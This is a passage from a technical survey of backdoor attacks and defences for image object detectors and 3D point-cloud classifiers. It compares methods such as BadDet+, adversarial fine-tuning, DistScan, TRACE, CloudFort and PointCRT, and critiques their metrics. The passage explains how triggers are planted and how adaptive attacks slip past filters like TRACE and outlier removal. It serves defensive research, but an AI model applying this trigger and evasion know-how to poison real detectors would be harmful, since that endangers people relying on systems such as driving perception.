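Some earlier papers judged disappearance attacks by mAP on triggered images, which can overstate their success. An attack called UBA lowered this mAP to 3.75% on Faster R-CNN, but only 44% of the objects disappeared. Dunnett and colleagues found duplicate and phantom boxes near the objects, which lower precision without hiding anything.

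Earlier tests also fixed the size or position of the trigger. Align, another disappearance attack, had an ASR of 62% on Faster R-CNN when the trigger size was constant and 38% when it scaled with the object. Another criticism is that Morph needs a separate collection of fake objects, as well as pictures with enough empty space to insert them.

Dunnett and colleagues tested three detectors (FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO) on COCO and added YOLOv5 on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset. They also ran the detectors trained on traffic signs on photographs of signs with physical triggers. They scored each object separately, in an image where only that object carried a trigger. BadDet+ made 97% to 98% of objects disappear on COCO and 60% to 85% on the physical signs.

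They suggest that BadDet leaves the correct label in place on some detectors because of how those detectors match predictions to objects during training. They argue that DINO and YOLOv5 match one prediction to each object, so training concentrates on replacing that one label, while FCOS and Faster R-CNN can match several. This explanation fits the traffic-sign results, where DINO and YOLOv5 had much lower TDRs. It fits the COCO results less well because DINO's TDR there was higher than Faster R-CNN's.

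Fine-tuning and FT-SAM were tested as defences on traffic signs, using 50 or 100 clean images and ten random selections of each size. The ASR of disappearance attacks usually stayed above 40% after the repair, compared with 84% to 98% before it. The BadDet and BadDet+ misclassification attacks also remained a serious threat, except for BadDet on FCOS after FT-SAM. BadDet+ had the cleaner success but was generally easier to weaken than BadDet.

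An ASR of 40% after brief fine-tuning is far too high for a safe detector, but it may be half the ASR before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that brief fine-tuning is not enough, but it does not show that fine-tuning has no effect.

Dunnett and colleagues left out pruning because existing methods target convolutional classifiers and would need careful re-implementation for a fair test on transformer detectors. They also excluded adversarial fine-tuning, which includes I-BAU and SAU, because it needs adversarial examples, and these are harder to define when an attack may either change a label or remove a box. These are reasonable grounds for a paper mainly about attacks, but the two remaining repair methods are similar, so their failure is weak evidence about classifier defences in general.

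The paper also states that no known repair designed for detectors works on every architecture. Fisher Information guided Purification, covered later, also has some detection results.

### Adversarial fine-tuning for detectors

In May 2026, the same team filled part of this gap. On image classifiers, adversarial fine-tuning alternates the same two steps as I-BAU, finding a small harmful change $\delta$ and training the model to withstand it:

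$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, had to change both steps.

They select one object, allow changes only inside its box, and use only the predictions that match that object. This stops thousands of background predictions from outweighing the few that matter. In the simpler of their two searches, classification-loss maximisation, they look for the change that most damages the object's classification.

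The other, soft-branch minimisation, tries to imitate both kinds of attack. Let $\tau$ be the confidence cut-off, $s_{\text{other}}$ the highest score for any wrong class and $s_{\max}$ the highest score for any class. The search uses the two losses

$$L_{\text{mis}}=\log\!\left(1+e^{\tau-s_{\text{other}}}\right),\qquad L_{\text{van}}=\log\!\left(1+e^{s_{\max}-\tau}\right)$$

The first loss falls as a wrong class's score approaches or passes the cut-off, and the second falls as all class scores drop below it. A further term favours a single dominant wrong class. The method weights the two losses by a softmax of their negatives, so the goal closer to being met gets more weight.

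With the formula as written, neither loss can get more than about 73% of the weight, because scores and cut-offs lie between 0 and 1 and the two losses therefore never differ by more than 1. The search can favour one kind of attack, but it always optimises for both. This contradicts Dunnett and colleagues' claim that the weighting selects almost a single goal when one is much easier than the other.

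The repair adds two terms to the usual training loss, one to raise the correct class's score above the cut-off and one to push the wrong classes' scores below it. The method also selects, preferably, objects that the detector already finds reliably, because weak detections are easily disturbed for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

The experiments cover DINO, FCOS and YOLOv5 on traffic signs and on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. The defender has 100 clean images for the signs and 500 for VOC, about 5% of the training data. The table gives medians. "mAP kept" compares clean mAP after the repair with clean mAP before it, and TDR covers only misclassification attacks.

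| Repair | VOC ASR | VOC TDR | VOC mAP kept | Signs ASR | Signs TDR | Signs mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.5% | 9.8% | 98.1% | 72.2% | 35.9% | 105.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 94.7% | 9.2% | 97.2% | 74.7% | 34.8% | 106.6% |
| FT-SAM | 94.8% | 15.6% | 99.5% | 65.3% | 42.7% | 93.1% |
| Classification-loss maximisation | 25.4% | 56.5% | 95.3% | 5.9% | 91.2% | 95.0% |
| Soft-branch minimisation | 16.3% | 67.6% | 90.0% | 3.7% | 86.1% | 90.5% |

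The improvement over the older repairs is large, and clean mAP falls by at most a tenth. But two of the three attacks in these medians aim at misclassification and only one at disappearance, so the overall ASR looks better than the disappearance result. The results below separate the two goals, first without and then with the additional repair terms.

| Dataset and search | Misclassification ASR | Disappearance ASR |
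|---|---|---|
| VOC, classification-loss maximisation | 31.9% → 17.4% | 36.7% → 38.5% |
| VOC, soft-branch minimisation | 64.9% → 12.6% | 36.4% → 37.9% |
| Signs, classification-loss maximisation | 3.2% → 0.9% | 10.2% → 11.2% |
| Signs, soft-branch minimisation | 23.9% → 1.4% | 13.8% → 25.1% |

The additional terms greatly reduced misclassification, but they slightly increased disappearance in most cases and almost doubled it in one. This is odd because one of the terms is meant to recover missing objects. The lower clean mAP may partly explain this, since any object that the repaired detector misses counts as a disappearance.

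Dunnett and colleagues recommend soft-branch minimisation as the most reliable choice when the defender does not know the attacker's goal. The VOC results support this recommendation, but on traffic signs the simpler search gave a lower ASR for both goals, a higher TDR and a better mAP.

Soft-branch minimisation works better than the simpler search when there is little data. With 1.25% of the training data, its overall attack success rate (ASR) was 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on signs, compared with 37.6% and 43.3% for the other method. On COCO, with 1,000 clean images, the median ASR stayed below 33% for both methods.

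The pruning results show why ASR alone can mislead. Pruning enough neurons brought the misclassification ASR below 50%, but only by severely damaging the detector, and the TDR did not improve. The disappearance ASR rose steadily with pruning, because objects missed by a damaged detector look the same as objects hidden by a successful attack.

The repair is slow because the search runs 30 steps for every batch. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, a batch of eight images took between 1.4 and 6.2 seconds. Soft-branch minimisation on DINO took 4.9 seconds per batch, so 30 passes through 500 images would take about two and a half hours, which is practical for a single repair.

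The choice of settings is a bigger concern. The strength of the additional terms, whether to search against the original or the updated detector, and the rule for matching predictions to objects all vary by architecture. Dunnett and colleagues chose these settings partly based on ASR and TDR, which a defender cannot measure without the trigger. They did not test Faster R-CNN, and the method does not address invented objects.

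### Searching for the trigger

Django and ODSCAN test whether a detector has a backdoor. Both use trigger inversion and need the detector's weights to calculate gradients.

A trigger in an object detector may change some boxes easily and others hardly at all, but earlier inversion methods assume it affects every example equally. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the boxes different weights when searching for the trigger. Shen and colleagues tested it on 168 models, covering three datasets, three architectures and two types of attack. They report accuracy up to 38% better than six baselines, with a tenth of the overhead. The 38% is the best case and doesn't show how accurate Django typically is.

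ODSCAN (2024) narrows its search by first using the suspect detector and a few clean images to select a few pairs of victim and target classes that the attack is most likely to involve. A carefully optimised adversarial patch can fool even a clean detector. To distinguish a real trigger from such a patch, ODSCAN considers both how often the patch works and the confidence scores of the resulting boxes.

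The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives results on 594 object-detection models from two rounds of the US TrojAI competition, 304 clean and 290 backdoored. ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 94%, and a scan took a few hundred seconds. The baselines averaged 61%, little better than the 51% that calling every model clean would score.

According to the report, ODSCAN looks for patches because attackers mainly target detectors in the physical world, where sticking a patch on an object is much easier than changing the whole scene. This approach makes sense for a traffic sign, but it offers less protection when the attacker can edit the image file or chooses an everyday object as the trigger.

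### Comparing modules and counting candidate boxes

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Liang, 2024) compares the module that proposes regions with the module that classifies them, and treats strong disagreement between the two as a sign of a backdoor. Because only two-stage detectors have both modules, the method can run on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLOv5.

It also includes a repair, but the two papers by Dunnett and colleagues contradict each other about the data the repair needs. *BadDet+* says it needs only clean data, while the May paper says it needs both clean and backdoor data. This matters because a defender who has examples of the trigger has a much easier job.

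*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) presents DistScan, a method that works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. DistScan counts the classes of the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. On clean images, a normal detector's candidates should follow roughly the same class frequencies as its training data. A backdoor can shift these frequencies even when no trigger is present. For instance, misclassification attacks tend to increase the count of the target class.

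If $P$ is the distribution of the candidates' classes and $R$ is the distribution in the training data, DistScan calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$D=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(R\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+R)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. $D$ is zero when the two match, and the defender flags the detector if it exceeds a threshold. This requires clean images, the candidate boxes and the class counts of the training data, but no weights.

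Wang and colleagues tested 288 detectors, 18 for each combination of dataset, architecture and condition. The four conditions were three scene-wide attacks and no attack. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three attacks. Half of the detectors in each comparison were clean.

| Dataset and detector | DistScan | Module comparison | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv5 | 100% | Cannot run | 50% |
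| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 96.3% | 75.0% | 50% |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 96.3% | Cannot run | 50% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 62.0% | 50% |

The abstract reports an improvement of 27.32 percentage points over the best applicable baseline. This figure comes only from the Faster R-CNN results, where the module comparison could run, while DistScan's overall average of 96.99% covers both architectures.

ODSCAN classified every detector as clean. This is not very surprising, since it looks for one class turning into another, and these attacks affect all classes at once. Some of the triggers were also patterned, while ODSCAN searches for a single-colour patch.

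The module comparison failed against the attack that floods the picture with false boxes, with an AUROC of 0.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. A higher score meant more disagreement between the two modules, so they disagreed less in every backdoored detector than in any clean one. The amount of disagreement did separate the two groups, but a defender who expected more of it in backdoored detectors would have mistaken the clean ones for backdoored.

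DistScan's reported accuracy is probably somewhat overstated. Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they used for the test. They also kept only attacks that lowered mAP on triggered images below 5%, which leaves out weak backdoors. On Faster R-CNN, DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. It uses cropped pictures of single objects for this detector, and switching to full images lowered accuracy on VOC from 96.3% to 67.6%. On COCO, raising the minimum confidence of the counted boxes from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%.

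In a broader test on VOC, with BadDet's attacks on single objects and two more detectors (YOLOv8 and DETR), the mean AUROC was 0.87 for DistScan, 0.73 for the module comparison and 0.58 for ODSCAN. This result is harder to attribute to a choice of attacks that suited DistScan. In practice, the class counts might come from the same supplier as the detector, and a dishonest supplier could change them to match the detector.

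### Checking images as they arrive

Zhang and colleagues' method, TRACE, rejects triggered images at inference without changing the detector. It needs only the detector's final output and some public images, so a customer could use it on a detector that runs on someone else's server.

TRACE faintly blends different backgrounds into the image and records how much the detector's confidence in each box varies. Confidence in an ordinary object depends partly on its surroundings, so it falls when a car appears against a volcano. A trigger that produces a false object works against almost any background, and confidence in that object hardly changes. Confidence is just as stable for some real objects with a uniform appearance, such as stop signs, so TRACE compares suspicious boxes with reference pictures and ignores those that match.

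A trigger that makes an object disappear has no box to watch. For this case, TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions. On a clean image, the detector finds it almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, its confidence drops sharply, and when it covers the trigger completely, the missing object may come back. If $V_{\text{paste}}$ and $V_{\text{background}}$ are the variances from the two checks and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the suspicion score is

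$$\text{TRACE}(x)=\sigma\big(V_{\text{paste}}\big)-\sigma\big(V_{\text{background}}\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 backdoored detectors, covering seven attacks on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of rejected images that contained a trigger. TRACE's averages for each dataset and detector ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 for Detector Cleanse, an earlier filter for detectors. If half of the test images contained a trigger, rejecting every image would score 0.67, so Detector Cleanse may have been almost useless. TRACE performed worst on DETR on both datasets where DETR was tested.

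The results show less resistance to adaptive attacks than the abstract claims. Zhang and colleagues trained backdoors with an additional penalty that makes triggered and clean images harder for TRACE to distinguish. With a weak penalty, the disappearance attack had an ASR of 89% and TRACE had an AUROC of 0.85. With a penalty ten times as strong, the ASR was still 75%, but the AUROC was only 0.58, which is close to guessing. This trade-off favours the attacker, because the attack still usually succeeds and mostly escapes the filter.

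TRACE also needs a lot of computation. With the recommended 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, the detector has to run about 80 times per image. Dunnett and colleagues consider this prohibitive if the defender has to check every image, and it surely is for live video.

A defence can also act before the detector is finished. *STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) protects detectors trained jointly by many participants, a few of whom may send malicious updates.

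### How far the results can be compared

These papers count different things.

| Defence | What the score counts | Attacks in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and adversarial fine-tuning | Triggered objects | Misclassification and disappearance of single objects |
| Django | Detectors | Two types of attack |
| ODSCAN | Detectors | The attacks in two TrojAI rounds |
| DistScan | Detectors | Three scene-wide attacks |
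| TRACE | Images | Single-object and scene-wide attacks |

DistScan's accuracy of 97% and TRACE's F1 score of 0.88 cannot be ranked against each other. A defender might well use both, DistScan before deployment and TRACE afterwards.

Even among methods that answer the same question, the ranking can depend on the attack. ODSCAN identified 94% of detectors correctly in the TrojAI test and 50% in Wang and colleagues' main test. Both results can be right, because ODSCAN looks for victim and target classes, which many of the TrojAI attacks have and the scene-wide attacks do not. Dunnett and colleagues point out that BadDet and several later attacks also affect objects of any class, so assuming one victim class already excludes much of the published literature.

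Attacks with similar names can also differ greatly in strength. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the weakest adaptive version of BadDet's disappearance attack had an ASR of 89%. When Dunnett and colleagues extended the same idea to objects of any class, it hid only 35% to 40% of them on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but 97% on DINO. The two tests used different detectors and victim objects, and possibly different scoring, so a defence that stops "object disappearance" in one paper may have faced a much weaker attack than the one used in another.

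The two 2026 papers by Dunnett and colleagues come closest to a consistent series because they use the same definition of ASR, the same traffic signs and mostly the same detectors. Their comparison of adversarial fine-tuning with older repair methods is the most reliable evidence here about removing a detector's backdoor, although one team built the main attack, the scoring and the defence. Wang and colleagues' re-test is the best direct comparison of methods that scan detectors for backdoors, but it would be more convincing if another group ran DistScan on the TrojAI models with a threshold fixed in advance.

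## Point clouds

The detectors in the previous section work on photographs. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to whatever its beam hits and records each hit as a point with three coordinates. Together, these points form a point cloud. The points have no order, so shuffling them leaves the cloud unchanged. The number of points also varies. A nearby car may have thousands and a distant pedestrian only a few.

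Most point-cloud backdoor tests use single objects from two datasets. ModelNet40 has 12,311 computer-made 3D models in 40 classes, such as chair, lamp and airplane. ShapeNetPart has about 15,000 shapes in 16 classes. Testers sample a fixed number of points, often 1,024, from the surface of each shape.

### How a network classifies an unordered set

PointNet, the first widely used network for raw point clouds, applies the same small network $h$ to every point $x$ in the cloud $X$. This gives each point a list of features. It then keeps only the highest value of each feature and passes these values to a classifier $g$:

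$$f(X)=g\Big(\max_{x\in X} h(x)\Big)$$

The maximum does not depend on the order of the points. Only the points that supply a maximum, called critical points, affect the output, so a few added points can change it if they supply enough of the maxima. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, examined one triggered cloud for each of their 36 attacks and found that some of the trigger's points were critical points in every case.

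PointNet++ applies PointNet's approach to small neighbourhoods of points first, then combines them into larger ones. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and learns from the differences between them. Xiang and colleagues measured clean accuracies on ModelNet40 of 88.5% for PointNet, 91.5% for PointNet++ and 91.4% for DGCNN.

### Patches, blending and trigger size

An image patch is a block of pixels at known rows and columns. Point clouds have no such grid, so researchers who want to use patches have to define them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, choose 32 points spread across the shape and treat each point's 32 nearest neighbours as a patch.

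Blending has no direct counterpart in point clouds. The Blended attack mixes each pixel with the pixel at the same position in another picture, but the fifth point in one cloud does not correspond to the fifth point in another. STRIP has the same problem because it overlays images. A tester could combine both objects' points in one cloud, but this would create a new shape rather than a faded version of the first.

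The size of a trigger is also harder to measure. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that covers few pixels, whereas a point-cloud attacker can add points, move them or rotate the whole object. Many studies use the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. This measure does not always match what people notice. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a rotation trigger had a larger Chamfer distance than a cluster of added points (5.31 against 4.08, in thousandths), but 20 participants found the cluster more suspicious (4.79 against 3.33 on a five-point scale).

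### The trigger families

The oldest family of attacks adds points to the cloud. Xiang and colleagues inserted a cluster of 32 points near the object, to imitate something like a ball that a pedestrian carries. On ModelNet40, they poisoned 15 clouds in a training set of nearly 9,000, all from one source class. The attack success rate on that class was at least 87% for every network and class pair.

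A second family of triggers rotates or deforms the whole shape. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2021) used a rotation as one of its triggers. It reports an ASR above 95% with false labels and around 50% with clean labels. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRBA, which bends each shape in a slightly different way.

Triggers in the third family make small changes to the surface. IBAPC (2024) shifts points slightly across the whole cloud, while SPBA (Feng et al.) changes only patches where the surface is already complicated. Neither changes the number of points.

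The table gives Feng and colleagues' results at a poisoning rate of 10%, averaged over PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and a newer network, PointNext.

| Trigger | ModelNet40 clean accuracy | ModelNet40 ASR | ShapeNetPart clean accuracy | ShapeNetPart ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | – | 98.8% | – |
| Added points | 89.8% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Rotation by 10° | 89.1% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
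| Deformation (IRBA) | 89.2% | 94.1% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Small shifts everywhere (IBAPC) | 88.7% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Selected patches (SPBA) | 89.2% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

All five attacks start from a high ASR, so attack strength alone does not explain why a defence fails against one and not another. But none of the three families includes triggers that leave the geometry unchanged. LiDAR also records how strongly each point reflects the beam, and *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a uniform shift in this reflection intensity as the trigger. The points do not move, so a defence that looks for misplaced points cannot detect the trigger. A defender could discard the intensity values, but the network would then lose information that it uses.

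### Outlier removal and the choice of neighbours

Statistical outlier removal is a standard way to clean up noisy scans. For each point, the defender calculates the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The defender then deletes points whose average distance is too many standard deviations above the mean for the cloud. Some versions also delete points that are too close together.

DUP-Net, a 2019 defence, first removes outliers, then uses an upsampling network to add points and restore the density of the surface. It was designed for adversarial examples, not backdoors.

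Xiang and colleagues tested only the removal step, with $k=2$. In one version of their trigger, the points lay evenly on a sphere of fixed size. In another, the researchers adjusted the sphere's size so that its points were about as dense as the object's. The table gives the ASR before and after removal, averaged over the seven pairs of source and target classes on ModelNet40.

| Network | Fixed-size sphere | Density-matched sphere |
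|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 94.0% → 31.0% | 96.0% → 93.6% |
| PointNet++ | 94.6% → 32.2% | 96.9% → 92.0% |
| DGCNN | 93.2% → 29.4% | 93.9% → 88.7% |

The filter hardly affected the density-matched sphere, which is in effect an adaptive attack, so a test with only the fixed-size sphere would have made the filter look fairly good. The filter also failed against the fixed-size sphere on objects from KITTI, a dataset of real street scans, where the attack success rate on PointNet stayed at 88% or more. Real scans have uneven density, so the filter may have treated few distances as abnormal.

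Random sampling can help the filter a little. The networks receive a random half of the 2,048 points in each ModelNet40 cloud. If the trigger has five points, the chance that sampling removes all of them is $0.5^5$, or 3%. But with $k=2$, the filter will probably delete any cluster of fewer than three points, and the chance that fewer than three survive sampling is $(1+5+10)/32$, or 50%. Xiang and colleagues saw drops in ASR of about these sizes. With 15 or more trigger points, the ASR stayed above 80% even with the filter.

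In 2025 tests, Feng and colleagues applied the filter to PointNet++ at inference with a different setting, $k=60$. It lowered the ASR of added points from 98.9% to 46.5% and that of each other trigger by less than 2 percentage points. The larger $k$ may explain why the filter affected a compact cluster. The trigger had about 31 points, so the 60 nearest neighbours of each one had to include points outside the cluster, which were often far away, whereas with $k=2$ both neighbours can lie inside it.

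These two studies don't show how the filter affects clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy with the filter. Feng and colleagues report the same clean accuracy with and without it, to two decimals, for all five models. Their filter removes points whose distances are more than half a standard deviation above the mean, which would be about 31% of the points if the distances followed a normal distribution. Such a filter would be very unlikely to leave all five scores unchanged, so the figures probably come from the unfiltered networks.

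A defender can also filter the training set, which *STONE* (2025) describes as among the most effective defences before training. With the added points removed, the poisoned clouds would be ordinary mislabelled examples, with no trigger for the network to learn.

### When the training recipe gets the credit

Many people randomly rotate, scale or jitter point clouds during training to make the network more accurate. Feng and colleagues measured how this affects each trigger's ASR, again with PointNet++ on ModelNet40. The table gives their results.

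| Training | Added points | Rotation | IRBA | IBAPC | SPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random changes | 98.9% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Rotation up to 10°, one axis | 99.0% | 7.7% | 97.7% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Rotation up to 10°, three axes | 99.1% | 30.5% | 92.8% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Jitter | 98.7% | 95.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |

Suppose a network trained with random rotations about one axis has an ASR of 7.7% for the rotation trigger, and a new defence lowers it to 6%. The defence has reduced the ASR by 1.7 points. Comparing the 6% with the 96.7% in the first row would wrongly credit the defence with a reduction of 90.7 points. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring the ASR before and after the defence on the same trained network.

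The rotation trigger relies on ModelNet40's shapes all facing the same way, which makes a shape turned by 10° unusual. Random rotation protects against the trigger by making such shapes common, but it lowered clean accuracy from 89.6% to 86.8%.

The random rotation may also have shifted the trigger to a larger angle rather than removed the backdoor. If it is applied in both directions after the poisoning, clean training shapes appear at angles from −10° to 10° and poisoned ones from 0° to 20°. Between 0° and 10°, the training data contains about nine clean shapes for each poisoned one. Beyond 10°, it contains only poisoned shapes, so the network could still learn a larger rotation as the trigger. Feng and colleagues report results only for the 10° trigger, and a test at 15° would show whether this happens.

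### Restoring the surface

A defender can rebuild the object instead of only deleting suspicious points. IF-Defense (2020) first removes outliers and then uses a trained network to estimate the object's surface as a continuous function. It moves the remaining points onto that surface and spreads them evenly. Like DUP-Net, it comes from research on adversarial examples.

The method's design suits triggers that leave points off the surface, and it might also smooth away some small surface changes. There is no reason to expect it to undo a rotation, because a chair turned by 10° still has a normal chair surface.

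In 2025, Lian and colleagues proposed a restoration method that rebuilds the point cloud using cues from another type of data, which should remove the backdoor trigger. This could in principle correct errors that the point cloud alone does not reveal, provided the attacker has not also altered the second source. Feng and colleagues cite this method but did not test it against any of their five triggers, so their results do not show whether it handles the newer surface triggers.

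### Partition and voting

*CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence designed for backdoors that needs no clean data, training data or retraining. It divides the space around the object into eight regions with three perpendicular planes, makes eight reduced clouds, each with one region missing, and classifies them all. It then repeats this with the planes turned by 45° about each of the three axes in turn, giving 32 predictions in four groups.

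If a small trigger lies within one region in every group, seven of the eight reduced clouds in each group still contain it. Ideally, the attacker's class therefore gets 28 votes and the correct class gets 4. CloudFort flags a possible trigger if the predictions disagree in at least three groups but include only a few different labels. If it flags one, it returns the label whose vote count is closest to 4; otherwise, it keeps the network's original prediction.

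This rule can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a clean night stand gets 26 votes for "night stand" and 6 for "dresser", with the 6 spread over three groups. CloudFort flags a trigger and returns "dresser", because 6 is closer to 4 than 26 is. Mistakes like this seem most likely for classes that look alike.

The rule also cannot handle a trigger that affects the whole object. Removing one region from a rotated chair leaves the rest rotated, so all 32 votes may go to the attacker's class. CloudFort would then accept the input because the votes agree.

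Lan and colleagues tested three networks on ModelNet40 with eight pairs of source and target classes. They report much better security with no loss of accuracy on clean objects, but only against the added-point attack by Xiang and colleagues. They trained with random rotation and jitter, so a rotation trigger would have raised the problem of credit described above. That problem matters little for the added-point attack, because random rotation barely changes its ASR.

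An older voting method, PointGuard, classifies many random samples of the cloud and takes the majority label. It has a mathematical guarantee against adversarial examples, but Lan and colleagues say it often loses an unacceptable amount of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Detecting triggered clouds and poisoned training data

PointCRT, a detector from 2023, corrupts each incoming point cloud in several ways and measures how stable the prediction is. A separate classifier, which needs clean examples for reference, then flags predictions that are suspiciously stable. In tests by Feng and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.98 for added points, 0.93 for IBAPC and 0.78 for rotation. Rotation was the hardest of the five triggers for PointCRT to detect, followed by SPBA. Rotation is also the easiest to weaken through training, which is a good reason to test a defence on more than one trigger family.

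FLARE works on a network's internal activity, so Feng and colleagues could apply it to point clouds without adapting it. It divides the training examples into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned. On DGCNN, it detected 57% of clouds poisoned with added points, 62% with rotation, 48% with IRBA, 38% with IBAPC and 30% with SPBA. The results don't include how many clean clouds it discarded by mistake.

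Catching 57% of the poisoned clouds would probably not stop the attack. At a 10% poisoning rate, ModelNet40 would have about 984 poisoned clouds, and about 424 would remain. Xiang and colleagues needed only 15 for a similar trigger, but their attack used only one source class and may have been easier to learn.

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) adapted trigger inversion to point clouds in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, because existing backdoor defences could not detect their attack. Their method needs neither the training set nor clean classifiers for comparison, and they report that it works on ModelNet40. Lan and colleagues object that it only detects the backdoor. The user still has to remove the poisoned examples and retrain the network, or repair it in some other way. The next section covers Fisher Information guided Purification, a repair method that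 its inventors also tested on point clouds.

### LiDAR detectors in driving scenes

A driving scene has around 100,000 points and many objects, and a LiDAR detector has to find the box around each object itself. The KITTI test by Xiang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the dataset's own boxes to cut out each object before classifying it.

Several attacks on LiDAR detectors already exist. *MOBA* (2025) compares physical triggers on three detectors that use only LiDAR and one that combines it with a camera. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) present what they believe is the first clean-label attack that makes an ordinary LiDAR detector mistake one object for another. They add a sphere of points to a car in 16 of 3,260 training scenes and leave all labels correct. At test time, they add the sphere to a pedestrian or cyclist, which the detector should then report as a car.

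Their main detector is PointPillars, which divides the scene into vertical columns. They also attack SECOND, which divides it into small boxes, but with a 10% poisoning rate and looser scoring. As a control, they repeat each experiment with a sphere of random points instead of optimised ones. The table gives averages for pedestrians and cyclists at a confidence cut-off of 0.1.

| Detector and trigger | Clean mAP | Reported as a car | Vanished | Total disrupted |
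|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random sphere | 55.9% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| PointPillars, optimised sphere | 57.5% | 73.0% | 26.0% | 99.0% |
| SECOND, random sphere | 52.7% | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84.0% |
| SECOND, optimised sphere | 53.4% | 47.5% | 27.0% | 74.5% |

The cut-off matters as much here as it does for image detectors. On SECOND, the random sphere produced more false cars than the optimised one at a cut-off of 0.1, but at 0.5 its rate fell to 8.0%, compared with 25.5% for the optimised sphere. All the results come from a single training run and from points that Parsons and Li added to the data digitally.

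Parsons and Li tested no defences. They discuss why the existing ones may not work.

| Defence | Problem in a driving scene |
|---|---|
| Activation clustering, Spectral Signatures | One scene holds many objects, so it is unclear what counts as one example, and ordinary objects dilute the trigger's effect |
| CloudFort | It needs one label per input |
| PointCRT | It needs one label per input and clean examples for reference |
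| Outlier removal, DUP-Net, IF-Defense | They suit clouds of a few thousand points, and may delete the few points on a distant pedestrian |
| Neural Cleanse | It needs one trigger per class and a small, bounded input space |

Not all of these problems rule out a defence. Django and ODSCAN already use trigger inversion on image detectors, so the fact that a detector outputs a list of boxes does not by itself prevent inversion. A defender could also cut out the points in each predicted box and run CloudFort or PointCRT on them. This might expose a pedestrian whom the detector reports as a car, but it would miss one the detector fails to report, because there would be no box to cut out. A tester could easily measure how outlier removal affects distant pedestrians by comparing the detector's average precision on them with and without it.

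Before testing a defence against this attack, researchers need to measure how adding the sphere to objects affects a detector trained without poisoned data, a control that Parsons and Li do not report. Even a random sphere disrupted every pedestrian and cyclist on PointPillars, and total disruption varied much less with the poisoning rate than the number of false cars did. Much of the disruption may therefore come from a thousand extra points covering the object rather than from a backdoor. If a clean detector also misses 90% of pedestrians carrying the sphere, even a perfect repair could not reduce their disruption below 90%.

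## One defence tested on five tasks

Most of the evidence on video, object detection and point clouds comes from separate teams, each with its own attacks, models and defences. By contrast, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) report testing one repair method, FIP, on image recognition, object detection, action recognition in video, point clouds and machine translation in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. By their count, the tests cover 11 datasets and 14 attacks. The models include convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

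### Backdoors and sharp minima

Training moves a network's weights until the loss reaches a low point, or minimum. A minimum is flat if moving the weights a little hardly changes the loss, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. The usual measure of sharpness is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

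Karim and colleagues claim that a backdoored network settles in a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the largest eigenvalue was 573.8 before repair, 8.4 after ANP and 2.8 after FIP. The ASR of the same three models was 100%, 6.87% and 1.86%. With Blended and two other attacks, the eigenvalue was between 564 and 716 before repair and below 3 after FIP.

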